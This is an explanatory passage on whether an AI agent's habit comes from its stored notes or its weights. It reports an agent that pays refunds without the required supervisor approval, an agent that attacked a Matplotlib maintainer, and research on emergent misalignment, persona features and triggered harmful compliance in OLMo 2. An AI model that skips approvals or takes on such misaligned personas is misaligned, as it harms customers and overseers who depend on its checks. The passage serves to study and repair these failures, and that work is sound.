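One reason to assign values to the whole agent is that the model does nothing without a context, and customers deal with the combined result of its weights, instructions and notes. Two agents with identical weights but different memory stores could behave differently for years. If a note consistently guides an agent's decisions, and the agent writes it again after someone deletes it, the note plays much the same role as a value does in a person. The agent that attacked the Matplotlib maintainer kept a character file while its operator switched between models. If it was combative under all of them, the combativeness belonged to the file more than to any one model.

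The case for the model starts from the fact that a note has no effect until a model interprets it. Ludwig makes a similar point about beliefs. Someone who believes you have insulted them may do nothing, insult you back or plan your downfall, depending on their other beliefs and desires. Similarly, after reading that approvals are a formality, one model might pay, while another might ask the supervisor whether this is true. If an agent drops a habit as soon as somebody deletes one line of the note, it was arguably following advice rather than acting on a value of its own.

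Each view suits a different prediction. The shop should study the whole agent to predict what the agent will do tomorrow with its current notes, but it needs to know about the model to predict how the agent will respond to a note the agent hasn't seen.

### Transplanting the note

Transplanting the lesson into a fresh copy of the agent, as in the counterfactual injection described earlier, shows whether the lesson is sufficient in that copy. If the weights haven't changed, the shop would learn as little from copying the entire memory store as from wiping it completely.

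If the fresh copy starts paying without asking, either account could still be right, because the note could have triggered an existing tendency or created a new one. If the copy keeps asking, the lesson's effect depended on something else in the changed agent, such as another note or the retrained weights.

The shop can learn more by putting the lesson into different models. If models from several developers all start paying at similar rates, the rule probably comes from the lesson, but if only the shop's model does, that model's existing disposition probably matters. Similar rates in every model wouldn't be conclusive, though, since their developers may all have trained them to please customers.

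Shao and colleagues came close to this when they tested seven models with invented case records, but they didn't use a note from an agent that had changed in ordinary use.

The shop should transplant the note exactly as the software stored it. Dabas and colleagues found that memory software often stripped a preference of its personal context and saved it as a general directive. A remark about skimming novels could become an instruction to be quick about everything. The software would then have created part of the disposition, and transplanting the customer's original words would not reproduce that part.

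### Neutral and scrambled text

If the agent keeps paying when a note about opening hours replaces the lesson, that suggests almost any text can bring out the tendency. If the agent goes back to asking, the content mattered, as it did in Dabas and colleagues' experiment. But content can also matter when a text only triggers an existing habit, so this result doesn't show that the lesson created the habit.

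Scrambling the lesson keeps its words but destroys the statement. If the scrambled version works nearly as well, the model is probably reacting to words it already associated with paying, because jumbled words can't teach it a rule. Dabas and colleagues describe how this might happen with tools, where the word "economy" in a memory about travel can lead a model to choose an "economy" setting in an unrelated tool. If the scrambled version has no effect, the agent needed the statement, which again fits both accounts.

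The replacement can also be a different excuse or the opposite instruction, as in the last two rows of the table. If weak excuses have a large effect and an instruction to ask has only a small one, the model was probably already disposed to pay.

OLMo 2, which sometimes complied with harmful requests when the user added a word limit, is an unusually clear case of triggering. Xiao and Aranguri found that other harmless additions, such as "use only exclamation marks", also worked. None of these instructions describes the harmful behaviour. An ablation would correctly show that deleting the word limit makes the model refuse again, but the structuring cause was the preference training.

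### Unrelated tasks

The shop can also check whether the lesson changes the agent's behavior in tasks unrelated to refunds. If the agent skips approval only for refunds, the lesson may have supplied a specific rule, although the model could already have had an equally specific leaning. If the agent starts misleading customers about delivery dates, the model has gone well beyond the note.

The result has to be compared with the note's wording. The lesson also included an instruction to decide quickly, which would still cover hasty address changes. The memories about reading habits in Dabas and colleagues' study contained no rule about merging product catalogues, so the model must have made that connection itself. A broad effect therefore favours the view that the note brought out something general, but it doesn't show whether that was carelessness or a habit of applying every user preference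 too widely.

### Persona features and emergent misalignment

The same question arises for changes in the weights. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated areas. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts the original discovery, in which a model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. The effect largely disappeared when the training presented the same code as material for a security course. The code contained nothing about dictators, so that part of the behaviour must have come from a source other than the code.

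*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traces emergent misalignment to features inside the model that correspond to misaligned characters, or personas. Training on bad data from a narrow field activates these features. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues asked what text the features correspond to. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, and trained a control version of each on good advice in the same field. In the harmful versions, 17% to 35% of answers to eight general questions were misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% in the controls.

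To find what had changed, they used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into many features that often respond to recognisable themes. For each feature i they computed

shiftᵢ = average activation in the harmful version − average activation in the control.

After the harmful training, features for sarcasm, manipulation and characters free of the usual restrictions were more active, while features for refusal and for being an assistant were less active. Vetter and colleagues then boosted single features in models without that training. Boosting one feature made 62% of Gemma 3 27B's answers misaligned, compared with 35% after harmful training. Only about a fifth of the features they selected had such an effect, but randomly chosen features in the three other models almost never did.

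They then ranked a million web pages by how strongly each activated the features. The developers don't publish their training data, so these pages came from an open collection of similar text. Pages about fictional villains, domination and coercive control ranked highly, as did mocking opinion pieces on many subjects.

Fine-tuning on cleaned-up versions of these pages did not reliably cause misalignment. The highest rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When Gemma 3 was fine-tuned on question-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote with the pages as inspiration, misalignment reached 10.4%, with less than 10% of answers incoherent. Pairs inspired by random pages produced 4.0%. The subject matter therefore contributed, but only when the training text looked like an assistant answering a user.

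Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach the assistant role to a persona the model already has, rather than teach the model a new one. Their method can't rule out that training also built something new, because it only detects changes in existing features. It also doesn't show that the model learned its personas from pages like these. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge this, and Nautiyal makes the same criticism.

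Nadaf provides stronger evidence that the structure existed beforehand, by looking for it before any harmful fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-14B processed identical responses after an instruction that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious. The differences in its activations gave a small set of directions for each of four subjects, and the four sets overlapped about 657 times as much as random sets would.

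Without intervention, harmful fine-tuning made 27.7% of answers misaligned. When Nadaf removed the directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning, the rate was zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, without harmful training, produced rates of up to 45.4%.

These results strongly suggest that the examples used directions already in the model, but they are weaker evidence that the examples did nothing else. Removing the directions during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so it may have lost the ability to portray any bad character. Removing them after training instead eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. Training may have built other routes to the behaviour, or the later removal may have been less effective. These results all come from one model, which its developer had already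 trained as an assistant, so it's also unclear when the directions first formed.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers another possibility, that harmful training damages the model's ability to keep personas distinct. It proposes training a model on harmful data while preserving how it answers questionnaires in other personas. If the assistant still became harmful, a shift towards existing bad characters would be enough to explain the change.

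Training can also create a disposition that the model lacked before. Nautiyal trained a model to answer "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", nonsense words it had had no reason to connect. In one run, a model retrained without the rewarded responses still answered about 65% of test prompts with "QZXBT". Nautiyal attributes this to the ten warm-up examples, which had created the habit before the rewards strengthened it.

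### What each answer means for the repair

If the lesson supplied the rule, the shop can delete the lesson and any notes derived from it, then restrict what the agent may store. If the model already tended to pay such refunds, deletion removes only one of many possible triggers, and the next note about an impatient customer may have the same effect. The shop would then need to retrain the model. It could also set the payment tool to block refunds above $500 without a supervisor's approval, which would work in either case.

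The shop can check a repair by giving the agent progressively weaker excuses and finding the weakest one that brings the habit back. Nadaf ran a similar test after editing a model's weights to remove the persona directions. Producing misalignment took the same injection strength as before the edit, and about 97% of the directions had re-formed in the space the edit had cleared. An edited model can therefore pass ordinary tests and still have the disposition.

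If harmful training mainly activates an existing persona, a small amount of further training may be enough to reverse the effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that fine-tuning on a little harmless data can do this, even when the data is unrelated to alignment. However, the persona probably remains available for another harmful dataset to activate. Restoring the earlier weights has the same drawback, though it would remove the disposition completely if training had created it from nothing.

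Interfering with the persona during training can also backfire. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which pushing a model away from the persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. The experiment had only one training run per condition.

For OLMo 2, banning word limits would have been a poor repair, since many other harmless instructions had the same effect. Removing or relabelling the faulty preference pairs and retraining was much better. Xiao and Aranguri explain how those pairs arose. The developers collected responses from 20 models, had GPT-4o grade them, and used the highest-scoring response as the preferred one. Correcting the pairs repairs this model, but the developers' next dataset may contain the same fault unless they also change the grading.
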